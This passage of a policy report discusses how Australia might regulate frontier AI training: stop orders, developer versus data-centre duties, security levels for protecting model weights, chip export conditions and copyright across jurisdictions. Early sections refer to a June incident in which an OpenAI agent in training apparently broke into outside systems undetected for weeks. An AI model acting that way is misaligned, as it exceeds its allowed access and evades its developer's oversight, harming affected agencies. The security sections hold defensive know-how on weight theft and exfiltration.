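The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market, but ending sales would not have affected an unreleased agent in June. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, addressed training, internal deployment and a power to stop. The committee cannot change the law, but release-based rules leave these topics out.

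Internal deployment means a developer uses a model for its own work before, or instead of, selling it. The model might write the company's code, run its experiments or search the web for its researchers. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from testing, and OpenAI's phrase "training and evaluation" covers both. A law that applied to training but not to internal use would encourage arguments about whether an agent was being trained or used internally when it broke into a system. It would be simpler to apply the security and reporting duties whenever a model can affect systems outside the company, whatever the developer calls the activity.

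A regulator with the power to stop training would need to be able to use it quickly, but a mistaken order would be expensive. If each of the 71,000 chips at the 100 MW site in the earlier example costs US$2 an hour, stopping the site for a week would waste about US$24 million, 24 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The regulator should therefore have to state the danger and what the developer must do to resume, and a court should be able to review the order within days.

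Most incidents would need something narrower than a full stop to training. In June, the regulator could have told OpenAI to cut its agents off from the internet, or only from government websites, while the rest of the training continued. A full stop makes sense if the developer doesn't know how the model is getting out, or if a checkpoint turns out to have abilities that the developer cannot safely contain.

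### Developer or facility?

Nearly all of this work falls to the developer. If the June agent had been running at Western Downs, the landlord would have seen nothing unusual. Even a compute provider with network logs would have seen a computer contacting a public website about health statistics, which is roughly what OpenAI had asked the agent to do. The contents of such connections are normally encrypted. Only OpenAI, as the developer, had the record of what the agent was trying to do, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the relevant part.

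The operator can still admit inspectors, keep records of who entered the building, and cut the power. The compute provider can keep logs of jobs and network connections, and suspend a customer's account. The law should require both to preserve their records for a fixed period, so that an investigator can compare them with the developer's account of an incident. In June, such a comparison might have helped show how long the agent had been active and whether it had contacted other systems.

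Inspecting a data centre building is of limited use because an inspector there sees only the hardware. The test results, agent logs and risk assessments are in the developer's systems, which its staff may manage from another country. The duty to admit inspectors therefore has to bind the developer too, and cover its records wherever it keeps them.

Cutting the power has similar limits. It stops the computers at one site, but the developer still has its checkpoints and could resume elsewhere. If the run is split between buildings, switching off the wrong one would leave the agents active. A power cut could also affect other customers. An order to the developer should come first, followed by one to the compute provider or operator if the developer refuses or cannot be found.

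That backup is the best argument for involving the facility. A regulator may struggle to enforce an order against a foreign company with few staff in Australia, but a data centre at Western Downs is physically within its jurisdiction. The operator's duty should be simple, such as carrying out a lawful stop order within a set time, and the law should protect it from claims by its tenant when it complies. Making the operator responsible for the model's behaviour would be unfair, and would probably lead it to demand access to its customers' code and data.

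Some people think training in Australia would also make the developer duties work better. PM&C recommended encouraging frontier companies to bring research, training and safety work to Australia to "maximise leverage". Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, went further and said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, as So reports.

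The June case gives this argument limited support. OpenAI apologised, promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, and sent its chief strategy officer to answer questions in Sydney, all without any known frontier training in Australia. It presumably did so because it wants Australian customers and a good reputation. But this cooperation came after the government knew about the incident. Local training would make a stop order easier to enforce and might give officials better contacts among the engineers, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice its agent sooner.

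### One set of evidence for several governments

A developer could reasonably object that it already writes a framework for California and a risk report for Europe, will soon have to write an incident notice for New York, and that a fourth set of documents would take up safety staff's time without making any model safer. The burden would be largest for a new company with a small safety team. It would also grow if Australia attached the same duties to each facility, since a developer with three sites might have to prove the same things about one model three times.

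Governments usually deal with overlapping requirements through mutual recognition, in which they accept evidence prepared for each other. California's law already has a limited version. If the state designates a federal reporting rule as sufficient, a developer that complies with that rule does not have to report separately to the state. Australia could accept a European risk report as meeting its own risk-management duty and ask only for a supplement on local matters. It could also accept an evaluation by another country's safety institute, if that institute had tested the same version of the model with enough access.

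Recognition should cover each duty separately. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any, so compliance with it would be weak evidence that a developer had met Australia's evaluation duty. If Australia accepted any foreign regime as a whole, developers would choose the easiest one. The regulator should also be able to withdraw recognition if the foreign law changes, because California and New York can amend their statutes and the US federal government might override both.

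Incident notification is the one requirement that Australia cannot leave to others. Its agencies have to fix the vulnerability in the affected system, and a report to a California office 15 days after discovery would not help them do that. A developer could still use the same form for every government, and sending it to the Australian government as well would add very little cost.

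## What security must the facility itself meet?

Testing a model for dangerous abilities does little good if somebody then steals it, because the thief can run it without the developer's safeguards. The Australian government plans to make maintaining security controls one of six duties on frontier developers, but it has not said which attackers those controls must stop. That choice largely determines the cost, because good passwords and a fence will stop an amateur, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service may require a building designed differently.

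### What needs protecting, and from whom

The model weights are usually the main target. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported US$78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a US cent for each thousand tokens (about 750 words) the finished model processes. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. Weights are easier to defend than most secrets because nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes and it is hard to smuggle out unnoticed, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* explains. Research know-how is harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

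Attackers may also want to steal or alter the training data, some of which is confidential. Somebody who tampers with the data or code during a run could plant a hidden behaviour in the finished model. Others might want to stop the training. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. An attack on the cooling could also halt a run.

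Keeping a data centre running reliably does not protect its models from theft, and the two aims can conflict. Disconnecting a hall from the internet protects the model weights but prevents the hall from serving a public chatbot. Keeping spare copies of the weights protects against loss in a fire but gives thieves more places to steal them from.

Attackers range from criminals and disgruntled employees to governments. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats capable states and sophisticated insiders as the main threats to frontier training sites.

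### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of AI security now use a scale from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
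|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
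| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage for weights, limits on data leaving it, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

In this scheme, the attackers at SL4 can mount more than a hundred standard state operations a year. SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats, so a site that meets only SL2 may still be vulnerable to one of its own engineers.

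The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the weights being large. Over a 100-gigabit link, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model out of the building in under three minutes. If the hardware allowed only one megabit a second, the same theft would take about six months, yet the link could still carry roughly 20,000 words of text every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and damaging to legitimate work.

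They mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. At the top of the scale, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state determined to get in.

The levels describe attackers, and RAND says its lists of measures are not a complete standard, so a statute that only told companies to "meet SL3" would leave inspectors to decide what that involved. More exact standards are being developed. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop on AI data centres, published by NIST (2026), included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a US government framework.

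### What developers and governments ask for

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each of several dangerous abilities. For models that could greatly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends "2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google accepts that states might want a model good at cyberattacks, but argues that higher security would slow innovation too much, partly because defenders could use AI too. The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI.

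Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is stricter about weapons. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or once they can automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, but it promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as its present ones, which are meant to stop most attackers.

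Both companies justify holding back on security by arguing that a developer that pays for high security while its rivals do not will fall behind, and that the public gains little if thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, since a law could bind the rivals too, but it also serves the interests of companies that would rather not pay.

Governments have so far been less specific. The US government's AI Action Plan called for standards for high-security AI data centres, but Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to separate work. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to plan for insiders and non-state attackers, a standard close to SL3. Australia has not named a security level.

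### Do critical-infrastructure laws protect weights?

Whether Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers a data centre depends on who its customers are, with no threshold in megawatts. The customers that count are mainly governments, and companies that run other critical infrastructure and store important data there, such as personal information about at least 20,000 people. A small site full of hospital records can therefore be covered. A data centre that only trains models for one developer probably isn't, however large it is, unless the minister declares it critical.

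An operator under the Act must register its assets and run a risk-management programme that covers cyberattacks, staff, suppliers and physical hazards. Under the 2023 rules, it can meet the cyber requirement by reaching the lowest of three maturity levels in the Essential Eight, the government's list of basic defences. That level is designed to protect against attackers who use widely available tools, so it is nearer to SL1 than SL3.

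The reporting deadlines also suit power cuts better than theft. An operator has 12 hours to report an incident that significantly disrupts an essential service, and 72 hours to report one with a lesser effect, including a loss of confidential information. Stealing a copy of the weights would not disrupt any service, so the 72-hour deadline would apply.

The EU's NIS2 directive applies to data-centre and cloud companies of medium size or larger, which generally means at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. They must manage risks to their systems, send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, give details within 72 hours and normally file a final report a month later. Under a 2024 EU regulation, a breach of confidential data at a data centre counts as significant if it looks malicious, which should cover stolen model weights. But the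 directive's preamble excludes data centres that companies own and run for their own purposes. A developer that builds and runs its own data centre might therefore have no data-centre duties under NIS2, even though a landlord renting it the same facility would.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill avoids that gap by setting thresholds in megawatts. As introduced in November 2025, it covers data centres with at least 1 MW of computing load, or 10 MW if a company uses the site only for itself. Every frontier training site would exceed both. The bill uses the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as NIS2.

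The British government has kept adding to the bill. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers. On 19 October 2026, while the bill was still in Parliament, the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The same package would limit international information sharing to European partners and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Australia.

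Singapore has gone further than any of them by requiring licences. Its parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026, and Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore, and can act against operators that break their economic promises. Australia could use a similar licence to enforce its conditions on local investment as well as security.

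None of the Australian, EU or British infrastructure laws mentions model weights. They protect weights only through general rules on services and customers' data. AI laws address weights more directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers to protect the model itself, and its code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but they have to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a law that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. That makes more sense, because the search for a stolen model should start before it hurts someone.

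### Conditions attached to American chips

The US government can also influence the security of data centres abroad by refusing to let companies export advanced chips to them. In autumn 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its validated end-user scheme to data centres. An approved site could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, its owner had to give details of its physical security, computer networks, suppliers and customers, report to BIS, and allow US officials to inspect the site.

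In January 2025, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Australia was one of 18 close allies largely exempt. Companies seeking approval for large sites in other countries would have had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for cloud services handling unclassified data, along with conditions on staff, suppliers and reporting. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever those weights were stored. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

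The administration has since negotiated terms country by country. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would operate data centres. The UAE promised to align its security rules with America's and prevent the diversion of chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It said both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them in its announcement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Gulf sites have to meet anything like SL3, or whether American inspectors can enter at any time.

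These controls are mainly meant to keep chips away from China, and a site could account for every chip while protecting its model weights badly. They also do little for Australia, where buyers generally need no US licence for such chips. The US government therefore has no routine occasion to set conditions on the guards or networks at Western Downs. Australia can't easily use chip sales to impose such conditions itself, since it doesn't make the chips. But it could put the contents of the 2024 scheme, especially the customer list and the right to inspect, into its own permit or licence.

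### Who does what in a rented hall?

Suppose that a landlord runs the building at Western Downs, a cloud company owns the chips in one hall, and Anthropic rents them to train a model. A workable law might divide the main security tasks like this:

| Task | Operator | Compute provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Fences, guards, cameras and entry checks for the site | Locks and alarms on its own hall and racks; escorts for technicians | Checks that the arrangements are good enough before moving weights in |
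| Staff vetting | Guards, cleaners, power and cooling staff | Technicians and system administrators | Researchers and engineers who can reach the weights |
| Network separation | Keeps building controls apart from the computers | Keeps customers apart from each other and from its management network | Keeps weights apart from office systems, and decides which code can reach them |
| Encryption | Protects its own entry and control systems | Supplies chips, drives and links that support it | Encrypts weights and checkpoints, and holds the keys |
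| Logging | Records who enters and leaves | Records repairs, administrator actions and network traffic | Records every use and copy of the weights |

Security requires all three companies, as a routine repair shows. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians constantly carry parts in and out. Suppose a technician removes a broken drive that contains a piece of a checkpoint. The operator's guards know who he is and when he left. The compute provider knows which drive he took, and should have sent a colleague with him. If Anthropic encrypted the checkpoint and kept the key elsewhere, he cannot read the data on the drive.

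Encryption protects the weights less while the chips are working, because the chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing can shield the weights from other software on the same machine. But according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the server's main processor, and manufacturers do not promise that confidential computing will withstand a physical attack on the hardware. Until that changes, the developer has to rely on the landlord's guards and the provider's vetting, however good its own encryption is.

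The developer should therefore have the overall duty to keep weights only where the security arrangements as a whole are adequate, because only the developer knows how dangerous the model is and where all the copies are. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. An Australian rule that covered only the data hall would improve security at Western Downs but might not make the model harder to steal.

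### Is the highest level feasible at commercial scale?

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their draft, which security staff from several AI companies helped shape, assumes an attacker equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to US$1 billion.

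The draft would disconnect the company's most sensitive network from all outside networks. The weights would be kept in enclaves within that network. Each enclave would be in a single building and have a physical limit on how fast data could leave, and larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. Staff would enter through double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and two people would have to authorise critical operations. Shielding would block the stray signals that can reveal what a computer is doing.

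The draft's limits would make it very hard to spread a training run over several sites. The updates that the sites exchange are about as large as the model itself, so a link fast enough to carry them is also fast enough to steal the model. According to the draft, such training may prove infeasible, though one form of it might still work if storage drives were delivered daily. A regulator might welcome this restriction because a run in one building is easier to find and stop, but a developer that can't get enough power at any single site would not.

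Guards may be a small part of the cost of security. Staffing twenty guard posts day and night takes about 100 people, which would cost US$10 million a year at US$100,000 each. The 71,000 chips at the 100 MW site in the earlier example cost about US$1.2 billion a year at US$2 per chip per hour, so security rules that wasted 5% of their time would cost about US$62 million a year. Delays to researchers would add to that, and in a race between developers the delays might matter more than the money.

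Anthropic has started to measure this loss. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic was sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and was running jobs in them to see how much productivity fell. It planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. But the project did not focus on physical security of the same standard, so it is only partial evidence that a whole site could work this way. Anthropic has since added a separate goal for the physical security of data centres as it builds more of its own.

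Optimists have a better case for inference than for training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 sites that would only run finished models, using proven technologies such as data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Such a site can run a small, fixed set of programs, but researchers training a new model keep changing their code and bringing in outside data, which could carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues would screen all that data, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect what a sophisticated attacker might hide in it.

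Requiring SL5 for all frontier training in 2027 would therefore amount to a ban, and developers would train elsewhere. SL3 looks like a more realistic starting point for Australia, with SL4 for models that could help make new biological weapons or automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues hope developers will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but only if they have prepared years in advance, because it is too late to add shielded rooms and secure entrances once the need is urgent. Australia could still require large new training sites to include the walls, entrances and cable routes for a higher level from the start, and leave the more disruptive working rules until a particular model makes them necessary. At Western Downs, where construction may begin before the AI standards become law, the government would have to negotiate those features with the companies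 now.

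## Does copyright law depend on where a model is trained?

Copyright is territorial, so whether a developer needs permission to copy works for training depends largely on where its computers are. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a developer has to comply with the law of the country where it makes the copies, which may influence where it chooses to train.

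International treaties lead most countries to protect the same kinds of work, including works by foreigners. An American novelist can therefore sue under Australian law over copies made in Sydney, but authors generally have to rely on the law of the country where the copies were made. The treaties leave governments more freedom over exceptions. They require that an exception be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal ways of making money from a work, and not unreasonably harm the rights holder, but governments have interpreted these conditions very differently.

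### Which steps of a training run make copies?

Collecting training data almost always involves copying it. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads and stores each page. Often another organisation has already done this, such as Common Crawl, which stores billions of web pages for others to download. The LAION datasets contain only descriptions of images and links to them, so each developer that uses LAION has to download the images itself. A developer that moves a dataset to Sydney makes new copies there, even if somebody made the first ones lawfully in another country.

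Preparing the data makes more copies. Software splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a number. It can turn the numbers back into the same text, so this is hardly different from saving a book in a new file format. It is harder to decide whether a compressed image is a copy. In the UK Government's example of a cartoon mouse, ears and whiskers are generic, but a file that preserves the particular way the artist drew them is still a copy, however small the file is. Lawyers disagree about whether the most compressed forms used in training preserve enough of the artist's drawing to count as copies.

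During training, the chips load each batch of data into memory, use it and overwrite it. These copies may last only seconds, and some countries have exceptions for temporary copies. The copies in memory matter most if the developer keeps its dataset in Virginia and sends batches to chips in Sydney, because they might then be the only copies in Australia.

The last step, saving the model, is the most contested. Google told the UK Government that its models store "learned relationships" between tokens and are not databases. A model is too small to hold everything it was trained on. Fifteen trillion tokens at about four bytes each take up 60 terabytes, 30 times as much as a model with a trillion weights. But a model can memorise a passage that appears many times in the data, such as the words of a popular song. If it does, every checkpoint may contain a copy of the passage, and so may every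 server that later runs the model.

### Australia has no exception that fits

Under Australia's Copyright Act 1968, only the copyright owner may reproduce a work "in material form" or permit others to do so. *Training AI in Australia*, by the intellectual property firm FB Rice, explains that this covers any form of storage of a work or a substantial part of it, even if nobody can retrieve the work. A company infringes if it does this in Australia without permission. The paper concludes that the location of the servers determines where the copying happens. If the servers are in Queensland, the copying happens in Australia, even if engineers manage the training run from San Francisco and all the model's users are in Europe.

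The Act excuses some temporary copies. Section 43A covers those made in the course of a communication, and section 43B covers those that are a necessary part of a technical process of using a work. Section 43B might cover the batches in a chip's memory, but not if the use itself infringes copyright, the source is an infringing copy, or the source was made abroad in a way that would have infringed in Australia. That last exclusion would probably apply to a developer that streamed an unlicensed dataset from Virginia to Sydney, even if an American court had found the Virginia copy lawful.

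Australia also has no general fair use defence. Its "fair dealing" defences cover particular purposes, which Pinsent Masons' *What AI and copyright means for Australian data centre operators* lists as research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Lawyers generally regard these defences as too narrow for large-scale commercial training, although a developer could argue that its work is research.

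The remaining possibility was a text and data mining exception, which allows copying for computational analysis without a licence, but the Australian Government ruled one out in October 2025 and again in July 2026. No Australian court appears to have decided a case on AI training, but a developer that trained a commercial model at Western Downs on ordinary scraped web pages would very probably infringe copyright under current law.

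Where a model is trained affects how much the planned AI standards would add. For training inside Australia, copyright law already gives artists the control that Albanese promised them in July, and foreign artists have it too. The promise would change more for models trained overseas, which Australian copyright law barely covers.

FB Rice argues that clear rules make Australia an attractive place to train, because a developer with good records of its data can predict its costs and avoid disputes. This is plausible for a company training a specialised model on a few licensed archives, but much less plausible for a frontier developer, which even under clear rules would need permission from millions of people, many of whom it could not find.

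### The European Union allows mining unless the owner objects

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. The first is for scientific research organisations and cultural institutions. The second is open to anyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online works, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work, and anyone relying on the second can keep copies only for as long as the mining requires.

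Lawyers have argued about whether the general exception covers generative AI, because lawmakers were not thinking mainly of chatbots when they wrote the directive. *Like Company v Google* is the first case on the subject to reach the EU's highest court. According to REVERA, a law firm, it arose when somebody asked Google's chatbot to summarise a Hungarian article. The publisher sued over both the answer and the alleged use of its articles in training.

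On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that it refuse to answer the questions about training. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives his reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and training is not the kind of "online use" that press publishers' special right covers. He still gave his view that the mining exception generally permits training.

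He attached two limits (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). First, developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protections. Second, they must respect opt-outs. A robots.txt file, which is a standard file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, is enough to opt out. A sentence in a website's terms of use might also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

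This is good news for developers, but it is not yet law. The judges often follow an Advocate General but don't have to, and they could follow his advice without ruling on training. Szpunar (2026) warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. European Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen has also said that the exception covers AI training, according to CEPA, a policy research organisation. The European Parliament, however, has been exploring compulsory licences.

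A photographer can opt out by putting a robots.txt file on her own website, but the file doesn't cover copies of the same photograph on a newspaper's site or a fan's blog. Opting out also works poorly for anyone who learns about the option after a crawler has visited.

### The United Kingdom considered the European approach and dropped it

Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, and its separate exception for temporary copies is heavily qualified. In December 2024, the government proposed a broader mining exception that rights holders could opt out of, much like the EU's. The proposal received 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected it. Creative workers thought the opt-out was impractical, while some AI companies and researchers objected that the proposal would leave Britain more restrictive than its competitors.

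In its March 2026 report, the UK Government said the proposal was no longer its preferred option and that it would gather more evidence before changing the law. A company that trains a commercial model in London on unlicensed works is therefore in nearly the same legal position as one that does so in Sydney.

Large developers told the government that they train their foundation models outside Britain, usually in the United States. The restriction in British copyright law is more of a burden on smaller firms that fine-tune those models on specialised data. The report notes that these firms are less likely to be able to do this work in another country, so they have less choice about whether British law applies to them.

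### American courts are still deciding

In the United States, most developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. They consider the purpose of the copying (including whether it "transforms" the original into something new), the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Rights holders have reportedly filed over 70 copyright cases against AI companies, most of them involving fair use.

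In February 2025, a Delaware court issued the first decision on AI training and ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence. Ross had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a rival research tool. The court held that this was not fair use, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* reports. Ross's tool was not generative and competed directly with Westlaw, so the case is a poor guide to how courts will rule on chatbots.

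Two California judges ruled for developers in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that in many cases training without permission would be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

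Anthropic settled the piracy claims for US$1.5 billion. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the judge had found Anthropic stored more than 7 million pirated books. The payment covers roughly 500,000 works that met the settlement's conditions, or about US$3,000 each. The settlement set no precedent on training, but it shows that collecting training data can be expensive even when a court allows the training itself.

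Ross's appeal is the first on AI training and fair use to reach a federal appeals court. The Third Circuit heard it on 11 June 2026, and Baker Botts expected a ruling in late 2026 (*Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters*, 2026). According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judges' questions suggested they doubted that a system serving the same purpose as the original could be fair use. A ruling limited to direct competitors would leave most chatbot cases open. Any ruling would bind only the federal courts in that circuit, which does not include California or Virginia.

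### Japan and Singapore go further

Japan and Singapore have written their permission into statute, and neither has an opt-out like the EU's.

In Japan, a company may use a work for data analysis if the purpose is not to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" it expresses and the use does not unreasonably harm the rights holder. According to the UK Government's summary of the official guidance, this exception doesn't cover generating material similar to the originals, copying a database sold for data analysis, or taking works that the owner has restricted by technical means, including a robots.txt file. The last limit makes Japan's law more like the EU's than people often assume.

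Singapore permits copying for computational analysis, including commercial training, if the user has lawful access. A developer can also use an infringing copy if it did not know the copy was infringing. This protects a company that unknowingly buys a dataset containing infringing copies, but not one that knowingly downloads from a pirate library.

### A model trained abroad and sold at home

If liability depended only on where the copying took place, a developer could train a model in the most permissive country and sell it everywhere else. Rights holders have tried to prevent this by suing over the model itself.

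Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that, by the time of the trial, Getty accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain and dropped its claims about training. Rights holders rarely know which building a developer used to train a model. If Australia required developers to record where each training run took place, rights holders would have the evidence Getty lacked.

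Getty's remaining claim concerned imports. British law prohibits a company from importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" if it knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. An article made abroad can qualify if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes Getty's argument that making Stable Diffusion's weights in Britain would have been an infringement, so bringing them into the country was unlawful.

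On 4 November 2025, the High Court accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so model weights could in principle be an infringing copy. But it decided that a model that has never stored or reproduced any copyright works is not a copy of them. The judge did not decide whether training in Britain would have infringed copyright.

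Getty received permission to argue on appeal that an "infringing copy" does not have to contain a copy of the work. Tobitt (2025) quotes the judge as saying the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications". Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, training abroad will protect developers much less, because the test will be whether the training would have been lawful in Britain. But Stability AI let people download its weights. A developer that keeps its model in Virginia and lets British users send it questions imports no weights into Britain, so a Getty victory might not affect the largest closed models.

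The Munich Regional Court in Germany reached a different result a week after the High Court's ruling. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce when asked. The court held that the outputs were evidence that the model had memorised the lyrics, and treated the memorised lyrics as copies within the model. It also held that the mining exception didn't apply, because storing lyrics permanently in a model goes beyond analysing them.

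These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. The London judge had no evidence that the model stored pictures, while the Munich judges had evidence that the model in their case reproduced lyrics. The UK Government accepts that a British court might rule differently if there were evidence that a model contained a copy. On the Munich court's reasoning, copyright could also affect data centres that do no training, because a company that loads a model with a memorised song onto a server in Frankfurt makes a new copy there. Such a claim might be easier to make in Australia, where the definition of storage covers works that nobody can retrieve.

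### Europe's attempt to reach training everywhere

The EU's AI Act instead sets conditions for placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. Developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs from the mining exception. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they trained on, as the law firm Hannes Snellman explains. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright policy is required wherever the copying took place, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under weaker rules.

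The legal effect of this is uncertain. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself. The opt-out is also a limit on an exception to EU copyright, so a developer that made no copies in the EU could argue that it needed no exception and there was nothing to opt out of. However, the duty would achieve very little if it applied only to the minority of models trained in Europe, and Parliament and the member states presumably knew that when they adopted it.

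Even on the broad reading, the Act doesn't make copying in Virginia a copyright infringement in Europe. The Commission could fine a developer that ignored opt-outs up to 3% of its turnover, the same limit as for breaches of its other duties, but a novelist could not use the Act to claim royalties for each copy.

The summary is meant to help rights holders find out whether developers have respected their wishes. Under the Commission's template, developers list their main datasets and, for scraped material, the top 10% of web domains by volume, with a shorter list for small companies. They do not have to list individual works, so a newspaper may find its website in the summary, but a poet whose work appeared on a hundred small sites probably won't learn whether it was used. The summary would still give her lawyer a starting point. The requirement applies equally to models trained in Virginia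 and in Frankfurt.

### When is the data centre liable?

The developer is the obvious defendant because it chooses the training data. But if the developer has few assets in the country, rights holders have a reason to sue the data centre operator or the compute provider too.

In Australia, a company infringes copyright if it authorises somebody else to copy a work there without the copyright owner's permission. Courts must consider the company's power to prevent the copying, its relationship with the person doing it, and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent it. In 1975, the High Court found that the University of New South Wales had authorised copying by leaving photocopiers in its library without adequate controls. In 2012, the court found that an internet provider, iiNet, had not authorised its customers' illegal film downloads. Film companies had sent iiNet thousands of notices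 about the downloads, but its only real power was to cut off a customer's internet connection.

A landlord at Western Downs looks much more like iiNet. It can cut the power, but it has no control over which files its tenant copies. A compute provider is closer to the university, because it supplies the machines that do the copying, though it usually can't see the data. Its legal position would worsen if a publisher sent it convincing evidence that a customer was training on pirated books and the provider did nothing.

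The provider could also count as making the copies itself. Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, let customers record television programmes on its servers by pressing a button. The Full Federal Court held in 2012 that Optus had made the recordings, either alone or together with the customer. A provider that rents out chips for any purpose differs from Optus, whose service was designed to copy television, but one that kept a ready-made training dataset on its servers for customers to use would closely resemble it.

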